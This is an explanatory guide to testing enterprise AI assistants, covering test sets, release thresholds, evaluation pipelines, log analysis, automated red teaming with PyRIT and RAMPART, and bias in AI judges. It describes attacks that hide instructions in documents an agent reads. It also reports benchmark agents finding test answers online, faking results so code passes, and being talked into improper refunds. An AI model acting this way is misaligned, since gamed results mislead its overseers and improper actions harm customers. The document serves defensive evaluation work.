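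Experts then write the correct answer for each case, list the points a good explanation must contain, and mark which documents the assistant may rely on. A second expert should check each list because it reflects one person's view, a weakness that Ali and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These are rules of thumb for coverage, and a company that needs a precise error rate may need many more runs.

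Synthetic cases fill gaps in the records. To test an anti-money-laundering assistant made by the Singapore firm Tookitaki, Resaro used 200 samples in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with realistic faults such as missing values and inconsistent numbers. Another tester, AIDX, used language models to turn 68 questions about culture, race, religion and safety into 680 attacks on the customer-service chatbots of Fourtitude, a systems integrator. The extra prompts were easy to produce, but testers learn less from ten variations on one question than from ten separate questions. When AIDX tested a public health chatbot, it found that synthetic prompts were not enough and that the tests also needed realistic user behaviour.

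Writing adversarial cases takes people who know the application. CheckMate is a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams. Its tester, Advai, began with 400 prompts from sources including two public collections for a quick first view, then had people write 386 more, some imitating the scams the service receives. The tailored attacks proved essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate. Across the pilot, testers used public benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications, mainly to test for general risks such as toxic content. The Dutch telecoms company KPN likewise found that public test results did not transfer to its work.

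A test set becomes outdated as circumstances change and attackers invent new techniques. If the retailer renegotiates a contract, for example, the old expected amount becomes wrong, and an assistant that gives the new one will fail. The retailer therefore records which document each expected answer depends on, so that a change to the document triggers a review of the answer. It also adds new cases from customer complaints.

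Test cases can also leak into tuning. An engineer reads the failed cases and edits the prompt until they pass, which raises the score, but the assistant may have improved only on those cases. eVal keeps one set of cases for tuning and a separate one for grading. The retailer splits its cases by customer, because two disputes under the same contract may be almost identical, and it keeps all variations of a synthetic case in the same set. Once engineers have used a graded case to fix a fault, it moves to the tuning set and testers replace it in the grading set.

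### Agreeing thresholds before seeing results

Setting the threshold before seeing the score removes the temptation to justify whatever result comes back. A team that sees 93% a week before launch can usually think of a reason why that is enough. In eVal, four people agree on the threshold: the owner of the business process, the owner of the model, someone from a risk department independent of both, and the person leading the evaluation. They describe the harm associated with each measure and exclude any measure with no material harm from the release decision, though testers can still report it.

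They then set two levels. The minimum threshold is the point below which the remaining risk would be unacceptable, given the checks people already perform. The target threshold is the point at which the risk department would accept lighter checks. The gap between the two should be at least as large as the expected sampling error, or the test cannot distinguish them. All four sign the document, and any change after the results arrive is recorded as a deviation.

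Writing thresholds down early also exposes mistakes in the plan. At the bank, the target for irrelevant sentences (under 55%) was looser than the minimum standard (under 50%). In one design, the model was to score its own hallucinations.

IMDA is more flexible about changes. It lets a company tighten a threshold if the failures turn out worse than expected, or relax it if they are minor or other safeguards contain them, provided there is evidence and a written record. This is reasonable, since testers learn things from failures that nobody could have known beforehand. But the case for relaxing a threshold tends to appear when a system has just missed it. The retailer requires the same four people to approve any change, and they choose these levels for the invoice-dispute assistant:

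| Measure | Minimum threshold | Target threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed amounts that are correct | 96% | 98% |
| Disputes handled without an unnecessary referral | 85% | 90% |
| Disclosures of another customer's data | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden instructions that change the outcome | 0 | 0 |

### Failures with a limit of zero

Improving one of the first two measures in the table tends to worsen the other. An assistant that refers more of the difficult disputes to employees will make fewer mistakes but save less time, and the retailer can reasonably choose a balance. The retailer does not want to risk disclosing a customer's confidential prices for the sake of faster service, so it allows no disclosures in testing. IMDA calls such limits hard gates and recommends them for severe or irreversible harm. Badagi and colleagues similarly distinguish mandatory gates from weighted scores.

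Attacks also need a strict limit because an attacker can keep trying. If each hidden instruction has an independent 2% chance of working, someone who uploads 50 documents with one in each has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The retailer has to fix every weakness that its test attacks expose, and it relies on employees and payment controls to contain attacks it has not thought of.

A system that passes every test can still fail in use. Testers need about 92,000 independent prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure when the failure rate is 0.01%. The pilot report and the Starter Kit both mistakenly put the number at about 10,000, which gives only a 63% chance. A company that passes a hard gate on a few hundred cases has shown that it fixed the failures it knew about, but rare ones could easily remain.

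### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

A sceptic could ask why the retailer requires 96% and not 95%. Published thresholds often come without a good reason for the exact number. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. Its developers explain that most users are harmless and no application can resist every attack, which justifies accepting less than 100% but doesn't explain the choice of 95%. At the bank, the minimum for key-element capture was 50% and the target was 55%, so systems much worse than the two models tested, which scored 99% and 96%, would have passed.

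One way to set a pass mark is to measure how well people do the job now. IMDA considers it reasonable to expect a system that takes over human work to perform at least as well as the humans did. Experienced staff at the retailer re-examine 500 closed disputes without seeing the original outcome and find the wrong amount in 20, or 4%, so the retailer sets its minimum at 96%.

Human error rates are useful for setting a pass mark only if someone measures them. When the bank's staff estimated from memory how long procedures took to rewrite by hand, all ten answers were 17, 25 or 33 hours, which suggests they were rough guesses. Even at the same error rate, an assistant can do more harm than clerks, because their mistakes tend to be scattered, while an assistant may misread the same contract clause every time and overcharge one customer for months.

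The other reply is to calculate the minimum from the harm managers will accept. Suppose the retailer's managers will accept wrong amounts reaching customers in at most 2% of the 100,000 disputes a year, or 2,000. If reviewers catch half of the assistant's errors, it can be wrong in 4% of disputes, which again gives a minimum accuracy of 96%. If they catch only 30%, it can be wrong in at most 2.9%, and the minimum rises to about 97%. The limit of 2,000 is still a choice, but managers can discuss it in terms of customers and money. They also need to measure the reviewers' catch rate before they sign, because the minimum depends on it.

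## Building the pipeline that runs the tests

The invented retailer has test cases and thresholds for its invoice-dispute assistant. It now needs software that runs the tests after every change to the assistant and keeps a record that an auditor can check months later. Engineers call a chain of automatic steps like this a pipeline.

### From a change to a record

Suppose an engineer rewrites a paragraph of the assistant's prompt. The pipeline then goes through six steps.

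1. **Trigger.** Saving the new prompt in the company's code repository starts the tests, as a change to ordinary software would. So does a change to the model, the search settings or the assistant's permissions.
2. **Freeze.** The pipeline gives the configuration an identifier and stores the version of every part, along with a copy of the contracts and invoices that the tests use.
3. **Run.** For each run, the test harness starts a fresh copy of the assistant in an isolated environment with invented accounts, and deletes it afterwards. If runs shared an environment, a case note from one could influence the answer in the next.
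4. **Log.** The harness saves every message, retrieved document, tool call and error.
5. **Score.** A short program compares the proposed amount with the correct one. Explanations need a judge model or a person.
6. **Export.** The pipeline writes a record of each run and sends the totals to the release gate.

Here is the record of one failed run. The customer's invoice charges for 46 cases of goods at $40 each, but only 37 arrived.

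| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| System | Inventory entry 037, invoice-dispute assistant |
| Trigger | Prompt edit, version 18 to version 19 |
| Configuration | C-0412, which lists the exact version of every part |
| Test case | D-214 in version 6 of the grading set, attempt 3 of 5 |
| Input | "You billed us for 46 cases. We received 37." |
| Context | Invoice, delivery record, contract |
| Correct answer | $1,480 |
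| Output | $1,840 |
| Actions | Opened the invoice and the contract |
| Infrastructure errors | None |
| Grader | Amount check, version 3 |
| Score | Fail: wrong amount |
| Thresholds | Version 2 |
| Time and log | 14 October 2026, 10:42, with a link to the full log |

The score shows only that the amount was wrong, but the engineer can see from the assistant's actions that it repeated the amount on the invoice because it never opened the delivery record. The engineer now knows to check the prompt and the search tool before suspecting the model's arithmetic.

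An auditor who asks why the gate held version 19 can trace the total back to the failed records and then to the logs, but also needs the rules that turned those results into a decision. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) apply this idea to security reviews in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. They store the scoring rules under a version number, pin the review to an exact copy of the software, and link each conclusion to its evidence.

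In one trial, researchers raised the scores of selected security controls to the maximum, then reran the same rules on the same copy of KServe, a tool for serving AI models. A summary index of its exposure to attack fell from 198 to 184. Nothing else had changed, so the higher scores caused the whole drop. The calculation is repeatable, but a person still assigns each control's score, and that person's judgement can be wrong. Similarly, the retailer's assistant gives varying answers, but anyone who applies version 2 of the thresholds to the saved results should reach the same decision.

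### One format for many systems

The retailer's 120 systems store their data in different ways. A chatbot saves conversations, while the tool that ranks job applicants saves a table of scores. If the systems run on six platforms and the retailer uses four testing tools, linking every platform to every tool takes 24 connections. With a shared format, each platform and each tool needs only one connection, for a total of ten.

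Retolaza Ardanaz (2026), in *Scalable Oversight*, a master's thesis, describes a pipeline of this kind at the Dutch telecoms company KPN. It has five components:

- **Source adapters** are small programs that convert each application's data into the shared format. Without them, every new application would need its own pipeline.
- **A shared data format** has fields for the input, the context, the correct answer and the output, plus optional ones such as the model's name. It allows the same scoring rules to work on data from any application.
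- **Versioned test settings** fix the test cases, thresholds and grader settings. Without them, nobody could tell whether a score moved because the application changed or because the test did.
- **Repeatable execution** means that engineers can run the same tests from their own computers, automatically after a code change, or through a workflow platform.
- **Exports for audit** contain the scores, logs, failure details and human reviews.

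An adapter may rename fields or add details such as a timestamp, but it may not change the thresholds or what counts as a pass. This rule keeps a team from lowering the standard when connecting its system.

KPN used the pipeline to test summaries of customer calls. The data came from a code repository for programmers and from Dataiku, a workflow platform that people can use without programming. One format therefore worked with two different kinds of software. But both handled the same task, so the thesis offers less evidence that the format would suit other tasks.

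Even for call summaries, the format lost information. KPN's test set listed separate facts that each summary had to preserve, such as the reason for the call, its outcome and the agreed follow-up. The export to OpenLayer, the platform that ran the tests, replaced them with a single reference summary, so OpenLayer could check less than KPN's own scoring did. Retolaza Ardanaz proposes including the extra fields in the export. The retailer would have the same problem if its format had room for "$1,480" but not for the list of points that a good explanation must contain. A shared format needs a few common fields and room for others that only some tasks use.

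OpenLayer also miscounted rows. In one run, 20 of the 21 completed checks passed. The one that failed was the row count, which the platform reported as 10 although the test set had 45 rows. An earlier run also gave a misleading count because of how the software handled multi-line text. The wrong count may be a harmless reporting error, or the platform may have skipped 35 cases and calculated its scores from the other 10.

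Retolaza Ardanaz stopped relying on the exact count and kept only a check for a minimum number of rows. That catches an empty or nearly empty test, but a low minimum would let the same fault through again. A stricter solution is to give every case an identifier and compare the identifiers that went in with those that came out. This also catches a platform that drops one case and counts another twice.

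### Running tests in parallel

If one run of the invoice-dispute assistant takes four minutes, 250 runs take almost 17 hours one after another, but only 20 minutes if they are split across 50 machines. An engineer can wait 20 minutes for a test before releasing a change, but is likely to skip one that takes 17 hours.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness called HAL that works this way on a much larger scale. It spreads tasks over hundreds of isolated virtual machines and shuts them down when the tasks finish. The researchers used it for 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. They report that it cut evaluation time from weeks to hours, and that connecting a new benchmark, which could previously take someone a week, now takes hours. To use HAL, an agent needs only one standard function that accepts a task and returns an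 answer, so the same agent can take many different tests.

Parallel testing creates its own errors. Model providers limit how many requests a customer can send, and 50 machines reach that limit sooner than one. Some agents failed silently when this happened, and the benchmark marked their missing answers as wrong. The retailer's record therefore has a separate field for infrastructure errors, and the harness repeats any run with such an error. The retailer has to define what counts as an infrastructure error before testing, or a team could dismiss an inconvenient failure as a network problem. Parallel runs also distort response times, so a company that cares about speed should measure it on a small sample of tests run one at a time.

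HAL's team also found that it could not always keep the model unchanged. The provider Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version the day it was released but kept the old name. Another service could send successive requests to copies of a model that ran at different numerical precision. A company that uses models through an outside provider should at least save the time of each run and any version details the provider returns, so that it can tell which results are affected if it later discovers a problem like these.

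### Reading the logs

An agent can pass a test without doing the task, or fail because the test environment broke. The score is the same either way. Kapoor and colleagues looked for such cases with Docent, software that uses a language model to search logs for specified behaviour. They found several problems that the scores had hidden:

- **Shortcuts.** On a web research test, there were eight cases in which agents found the test's own answers online. On two scientific tests, some agents typed plausible results into their code so that it would pass.
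- **Leaked data.** The official example agent for an airline customer-service test came with sample conversations that included real test questions. The team noticed only after spending $1,000 on evaluations that it then had to discard.
- **Tool failures.** On a test of reproducing published research, at least one tool call failed in 84% of the successful runs. Across three tests, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks or more.

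A harmless failure and a harmful one can also get the same score. An agent that gives up scores zero, and so does one that books a flight with the wrong credit card, as some agents did in the simulated bookings.

For each of three tests, people checked a sample of the logs that Docent had flagged, and they agreed with 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags. They did not measure how many cases Docent had missed, so the true number of shortcuts may be higher.

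Logs can also reveal faults in the test itself. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, use them to check whether an evaluation worked as intended. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, checked the airline test using logs from 13 models and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 (success on all five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

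The agents' behaviour was the same in both calculations. Scores of 20.8% on 50 tasks and 40% on 25 both amount to about ten solved tasks, because the agents had reliably solved almost none of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues removed. If those tasks really were faulty, the higher score is fairer. However, the search for faults began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so it was less likely to find mistakes that made a task too easy. A company should therefore also read the logs of some successful runs.

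Kirgis and colleagues then took 13 valid tasks in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy, and counted how often each model gave in. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to be talked into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The two models had similar pass^5 scores, so a retailer choosing between them on pass^5 alone would have missed this difference.

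Log analysis relies on language models, which make mistakes, and it uses money that could pay for more runs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a log is easier than completing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than extra runs. Their airline results support the second claim, because more runs of the 25 faulty tasks would have made the results more precise without correcting what the tasks measured.

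For this kind of analysis, a log has to contain everything the agent received, each step it took, and the grader's instructions and decision. A reader can't tell whether an agent cheated without knowing what its instructions allowed. These logs may include customers' personal data and test answers, so the company needs to limit access to them. Princeton University's *HAL* website encrypts its logs to keep automated scrapers from collecting them.

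The retailer's employees cannot read 30,000 logs a month, so a judge model searches all of them for specified behaviour, such as opening another customer's account, and employees read the ones it flags. For rare and serious behaviour, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a search that misses as little as possible, because people can easily discard a few false alarms. Employees also read a random sample of unflagged logs to estimate what the search misses.

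### Automating attacks and keeping what they find

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Software can do much of the repetitive work. It starts with a goal, such as making the assistant reveal the distinctive phrase in an invented customer's account. It takes an attack from a library or has a language model write one, sends it to the system, and scores the response. If the attack fails, the software can reword it or continue the conversation, up to a set number of tries.

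PyRIT, an open-source tool from Microsoft, automates this process. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, a service built on PyRIT, scores each pair of attack and response, calculates the share of attacks that succeeded, and produces a scorecard by risk and type of attack. Microsoft (2025) later added tests for agents, which cover leaks of sensitive data, prohibited actions and hidden instructions.

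The attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks are used. If ten of 100 attacks succeed, the rate is 10%. Adding 100 weak attacks that all fail lowers it to 5%, although the system is no safer. The rate is useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same attacks, but a low rate does not show that a system is ready for release.

These tools also need a realistic system to attack. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT tests the model's behaviour but does not itself run agents, operate their tools or check that a system enforces its restrictions. A company that tests only the assistant's replies could miss a forbidden payment. To catch one, the company has to run the attacks against a full copy of the system with dummy accounts, then check what changed in those accounts.

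Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, which is open-source like PyRIT. It uses PyRIT's attacks but fits into the tests that engineers already run when they change code. An adapter connects it to the agent, and it checks which tools the agent used and what effects they had. Its most developed tests cover instructions hidden in documents, emails and other material that an agent reads.

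RAMPART's main purpose is to turn each discovered fault into a permanent test. Suppose a red team finds a delivery note whose hidden text changes the outcome of a dispute. An engineer at the retailer writes a test that reproduces the problem and confirms that the current assistant fails it, since a test that already passes has not captured the fault. The engineer then fixes the assistant and reruns the test, along with variations of the original attack to make sure the fix does more than block one wording. From then on, the test runs after every change. Incidents in real use can become tests in the same way.

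An agent's behaviour varies between runs, so RAMPART can repeat a test and require the agent to act safely in a minimum share of runs, such as 80%. An 80% threshold is far too lenient for hidden instructions, because an attacker can keep trying. The retailer tolerates no successful attacks of this kind, so it requires every run to be safe.

Microsoft's announcement gives no figures on how many faults RAMPART has caught. Permanent tests are a sound way to check for known attacks, but passing a growing collection of them is little evidence that a system will resist new ones. The retailer therefore runs the permanent tests after every change and keeps searching for new attacks, with both software and people.

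### A central platform or tools for each team

A company with many AI systems has to decide who runs the evaluations. A central platform makes scores comparable and lets managers see which systems nobody has tested. In Microsoft's Foundry service, for example, administrators can require red teaming before an agent goes into use and see a list of agents that do not comply. A central team is also under less pressure to approve a particular product than the team that built it.

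Centralisation has two main weaknesses. The central team may not understand each system well enough to write good tests. For example, it would probably not know that one customer's contract has an unusual discount clause. A fault in the platform also affects every system at once. If the row-count fault had made OpenLayer skip cases, it could have undermined the results of every application on the platform.

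Teams that own their tools can write a test the day they add a feature, and they understand the failures. But they grade their own work, and a team with a deadline can delete a troublesome test. Different teams may each build their own version of the same harness, and some versions will go unmaintained when the engineer who wrote them leaves.

At Microsoft, product teams assess their own systems, while central groups run a shared testing platform and a red team that carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The company has also released ASSERT, an open-source framework that turns a written policy into tests. This could help a central team cover systems it does not know well. With RAMPART, engineers write and run the tests.

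The retailer divides the work in a similar way. A central group maintains the data format, the harness, the logs and the release gate. Each team writes its own adapter and test cases, because it knows its system best. A team can add a test at any time, but needs the central group's approval to remove one.

### Buying or building

Buying a platform gives a company a working harness and dashboards within weeks, and may suit employees who do not program. At KPN, a researcher used Dataiku to compare two versions of a summary tool side by side. But the buyer cannot easily inspect how the platform counts or scores, as KPN found with OpenLayer. A platform's standard measures may also fit the company's work poorly, and moving to another vendor is expensive if the test cases and results exist only in the first vendor's format.

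Building its own test harness gives a company control over the tests and logs, but it takes skilled engineers. The company also needs to keep paying people to maintain the harness, or its tests will stop working as models change. The team behind HAL, Princeton University's leaderboard, had to write the software that manages its virtual machines from scratch. It still depended on other people's code, and a fault in its logging library took months to fix even though the team had direct access to the library's engineers. When OpenAI removed a setting from two new models, several agents stopped working until somebody updated them. Princeton has since paused adding new models to the leaderboard while the team works on measuring reliability.

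Most companies will mix the two, as KPN did when it put its own adapters and data format around commercial platforms. Retolaza Ardanaz argues that this design would still work after a change of vendor if the new platform could read the shared format and return equivalent results. Retolaza Ardanaz did not test such a switch in the thesis, but the reasoning is a good guide to what a company should own. The retailer buys its harness and keeps the test cases, thresholds, adapters and raw logs in its own storage.

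Before relying on the harness, the retailer tests it with 45 finished runs whose correct scores it knows, including ten planted failures and two infrastructure errors. The harness must return all 45 identifiers, find the ten failures and report the two errors separately. The retailer repeats this check whenever the vendor updates the software.

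## Grading outputs with AI judges and human reviewers

The test harness records what the invoice-dispute assistant did, but the release gate needs a verdict on each run. A company can get one from a fixed rule, a judge model or a person.

A fixed rule is a short program that makes the same check every time. It suits anything that has one correct answer or leaves an exact trace, such as a proposed amount, a required format, a payment in the log or a canary phrase in a reply. Rules are cheap, but they work poorly on free text.

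A judge model can grade explanations that are worded differently. It receives the explanation, the invoice, the delivery record, the contract and a question such as "Do these documents support every factual statement?" It can grade thousands of explanations overnight, but it makes mistakes, and many of them are biased in the same direction.

Human reviewers are best at judgements that depend on knowledge of the business, and their verdicts are the standard for checking AI judges. But reviewers are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. In eVal, Ali and colleagues use software to record costs, and either an AI judge or a person to look for unsupported statements and missing points. Only people decide whether an agent referred the right cases to staff.

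### The biases of judge models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade its own output more favourably than other output of the same quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. A model may rank its own answer first because it is the best, so the study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

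Counting how often a judge picks itself would have given a different impression. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, and its gap was only 0.97 places. Hiding names does not remove self-preference, probably because the judges respond to a familiar style. When the researchers labelled each answer with the model that wrote it, the average gap shrank by 0.09 places.

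These rankings alone do not prove that the judges were wrong. A model writes what it treats as a good answer, so it will tend to approve of the result, and the doctors' review that could show which judges were right was still incomplete. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using criteria that a program can check. It compares twelve judges' verdicts on whether pieces of code would pass particular tests with the real results. Eight judges were significantly more likely to say that failing code would pass if they had written it themselves. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so even a high ratio can involve few errors. On simpler instructions, such as "no commas", the effect was statistically clear for only two judges.

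Judges also respond to how an answer looks. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five older models compare pairs of answers that differed only in formatting or in padding. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie and score 0. A judge that always chose the formatted or longer answer would score 1, and one that always chose the plain or shorter answer would score −1.

| Judge | Preference for formatted text | Preference for longer text |
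|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable, but four of the five AI judges favoured it more than people did. Those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs. Soumik found almost no bias towards whichever answer came first, though earlier research had stressed it. No judge scored above 0.04 for this bias.

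Length is harder to interpret, because a longer answer is sometimes more complete. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, and some of that improvement may have been deserved. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares twelve judges with human graders and finds that most of the judges favoured longer responses more than people did on most criteria.

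An engineer at the invented retailer could therefore raise the assistant's score by making its explanations longer or adding bullet points, so the retailer removes formatting before the judge sees an explanation. It also asks the judge yes-or-no questions about one explanation at a time, because Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers directly.

### Why a system should not grade itself

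Ali and colleagues never let a system's assessment of itself count towards a release decision. One reason is self-preference, and another is that the system and the grader would share the same weaknesses. A model that misreads a discount clause when it writes an explanation will probably misread it again when it grades that explanation, and so miss the error.

Using a sister model as the judge only partly helps, because Pombal and colleagues found that some judges also favoured other models from their own family. The retailer therefore chooses a judge from a different developer than its assistant's. If it later considers moving the assistant to the judge's model, it will need another judge for that comparison, because the current one would favour its own model.

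Another option is to take a majority vote among a panel of judges. Pombal and colleagues did this with five judges from different model families, which reduced self-preference without removing it. Voting helps less when most of the judges share a bias. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred formatted text, so a panel of those five would usually prefer it too.

### KPN's experiment with call summaries

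KPN also used the 45 call summaries in its test set to check whether automatic measures could distinguish good summaries from bad ones. Retolaza Ardanaz reports that human reviewers passed 12 of the summaries, failed 20 and left 13 undecided.

Two automatic measures then scored each summary against its transcript. UIEFID extracts pieces of information from the summary and checks whether each is consistent with the transcript. QAFactEval generates questions about the summary's claims, answers them from both the transcript and the summary, and compares the answers. Retolaza Ardanaz excluded the 13 undecided cases and looked for a threshold on each measure that would flag at least 80% of the bad summaries and at most 25% of the good ones.

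No threshold on either measure met both targets. Retolaza Ardanaz fell back on the threshold with the highest Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement that corrects for chance. For UIEFID that threshold was zero, at which it failed no summaries at all. QAFactEval did better:

| | Reviewers: bad | Reviewers: good |
|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval: fail | 16 | 7 |
| QAFactEval: pass | 4 | 5 |

It caught 16 of the 20 bad summaries (80%) but failed 7 of the 12 good ones (58%). Of the nine summaries it passed, four were bad.

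Kappa puts a number on how weak this is. QAFactEval and the reviewers agreed on 21 of 32 summaries, or 65.6%. But QAFactEval failed 23 of the 32 and the reviewers failed 20, so two graders handing out verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 55.5% of the time. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.656 − 0.555) / (1 − 0.555) = 0.23

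The final screening rule combined both measures with basic checks, such as a limit on length. It sent a summary to a person if either score was within 0.02 of its threshold or if the summary passed only one measure. Of the 45 summaries, 42 went to people, three passed automatically and none failed automatically. None failed automatically because UIEFID's threshold was zero, so a summary that failed QAFactEval still passed UIEFID and went to a person.

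Retolaza Ardanaz also tried the measures built into OpenLayer, KPN's testing platform. One of them, answerCorrectness, reached a kappa of 1.00 on a public set of conversations but 0.29 on KPN's summaries. The best pair of built-in measures reached 0.41 on KPN's data, and measures that count shared words reached 0.12. A vendor could have accurately advertised the public result and still badly misled KPN about how well the measure would work on its summaries.

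The sample had only 12 good summaries, so the share of good summaries that QAFactEval wrongly fails could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 81%, though even 32% exceeds the 25% limit. When Retolaza Ardanaz redrew the sample 300 times, the best QAFactEval threshold usually fell between 0.01 and 4.64, so a different set of 32 summaries could have produced a very different threshold. The same cases were also used to choose the thresholds and to measure their accuracy, which tends to make the accuracy look better than it is. Better measures may well work for call summaries, but reviewers could not decide on 13 of the 45, so those cases gave no settled standard for an automatic grader to match.

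### Correcting the judge's average

An AI judge can agree with human reviewers on nearly every output and still produce a misleading failure rate. If it misses a few failures but rarely marks a good output as a failure, the measured rate will be consistently too low.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated what happens when researchers use a judge's scores without correcting them. In one case, the judge had a kappa of 0.81, which most researchers would consider very good, but standard statistical tests still reported nonexistent differences about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Arawjo also constructed an example in which a judge that rewarded length scored a wordy writing assistant and a plainer version almost equally, although its scores agreed closely with human ones. After a correction based on 15 human grades per version,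 the plainer version was 1.43 points ahead on a 25-point scale.

The correction is called prediction-powered inference. The judge grades every output, and people grade a random sample of the same outputs. The difference between them on the sample is an estimate of the judge's error, which is then subtracted from the judge's overall result. Ali and colleagues write it this way:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(yᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(yᵢ) − h(yᵢ))

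Here θ̂ is the corrected rate, N is the number of outputs the judge graded, and n is the number that people also graded. For each output yᵢ, f is the judge's verdict and h is the human verdict, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The first sum covers all N outputs, and the second covers only the n that people also graded.

Suppose the retailer's AI judge grades 1,000 explanations and fails 4.0% of them. Human reviewers then grade a random 200 of the same explanations. The judge failed 4.5% of those 200 and the reviewers fail 6.5%, so the judge's failure rate is two percentage points too low.

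Corrected rate = 4.0% − (4.5% − 6.5%) = 6.0%

If the retailer had set a limit of 5%, the assistant would have passed under the judge's figure but failed under the corrected one. The judge flagged 40 of the 1,000 explanations. The correction suggests that about 60 are bad, but it adjusts only the average and does not identify the bad explanations that the judge missed.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the method is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, meaning that over many repetitions the corrected rates would average out to the rate people would have found. A more accurate judge makes each estimate more precise. The method treats human verdicts as the truth, so it cannot correct human mistakes.

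### Why the sample must be random

The sample that people check has to represent the judge's errors on all the outputs. If people check only the 40 explanations that the judge failed, the sample contains all of the judge's false alarms and none of the failures it missed. Suppose people overturn five of the 40. The judge failed 100% of this sample and people failed 87.5%, so the formula gives a failure rate of 4.0% − 12.5%, or −8.5%, which is impossible.

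Less obvious choices cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice because the results look plausible. For example, short explanations are quicker to grade, but a judge that favours length may make different mistakes on them than on long ones.

Engineers must keep the sample separate from the cases they use to tune the judge, as with the assistant's own test cases. Otherwise the judge will do better on the 200 explanations than on the other 800, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo counts even informal tweaks based on the sample as cheating.

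### Why rare failures remain uncertain

In the retailer's example, suppose the judge and the human reviewers disagree on six of the 200 explanations: five failures that the judge missed and one false alarm. Kappa is 0.71, which is good, but the two-point correction comes entirely from those six explanations. If the sample had happened to include two ordinary passes instead of two of the missed failures, the corrected rate would be 5.0% instead of 6.0%.

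The corrected rate therefore has a margin of error of about ±2.6 percentage points, compared with about ±3.4 points from the 200 human grades alone. By Arawjo's formula, the 200 human grades combined with the judge's give as precise an estimate as about 345 human grades alone. Grading more explanations with the judge would add little. Even if it graded a million, the margin would be about 2.4 points, because the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* has one term that shrinks as the judge grades more outputs and another that shrinks only as people grade more.

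The human sample may not help with rarer failures. If one output in 1,000 reveals another customer's prices, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no such case, and reviewers would then learn nothing about how often the judge misses one. For these failures, the retailer relies on fixed rules where it can, and on people reading every case the judge flags.

### A working routine

The retailer uses the following routine for every measure that needs a judge.

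1. **Write the question.** Experts turn "a good explanation" into yes-or-no questions and add examples of borderline cases.
2. **Tune the judge.** Engineers adjust its prompt on a set of human-graded explanations that they use for nothing else.
3. **Grade blind.** Two people from the finance team grade a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which version of the assistant wrote each explanation. A third settles any disagreement.
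4. **Check agreement.** The measure counts towards release only if kappa is at least 0.6, both between the two people and between the judge and the final human verdicts.
5. **Correct the average.** The pipeline applies the formula and reports the corrected rate with its margin of error.
6. **Send disputed cases to people.** A second judge from another developer grades the same explanations, and people decide wherever the two judges differ.
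7. **Recalibrate.** Any change to the judge's model or prompt means a new round of human grading.

The minimum kappa of 0.6 is eVal's rule. Raw agreement is a poor substitute for kappa when failures are rare. In the retailer's sample, a judge that passed everything would agree with people 93.5% of the time but have a kappa of zero. Arawjo's simulations support a similar minimum for a different reason. At a kappa of about 0.6, a corrected judge makes each human grade as informative as roughly one and a half human grades. Below about 0.4, it adds so little that the company might as well use the human grades alone.

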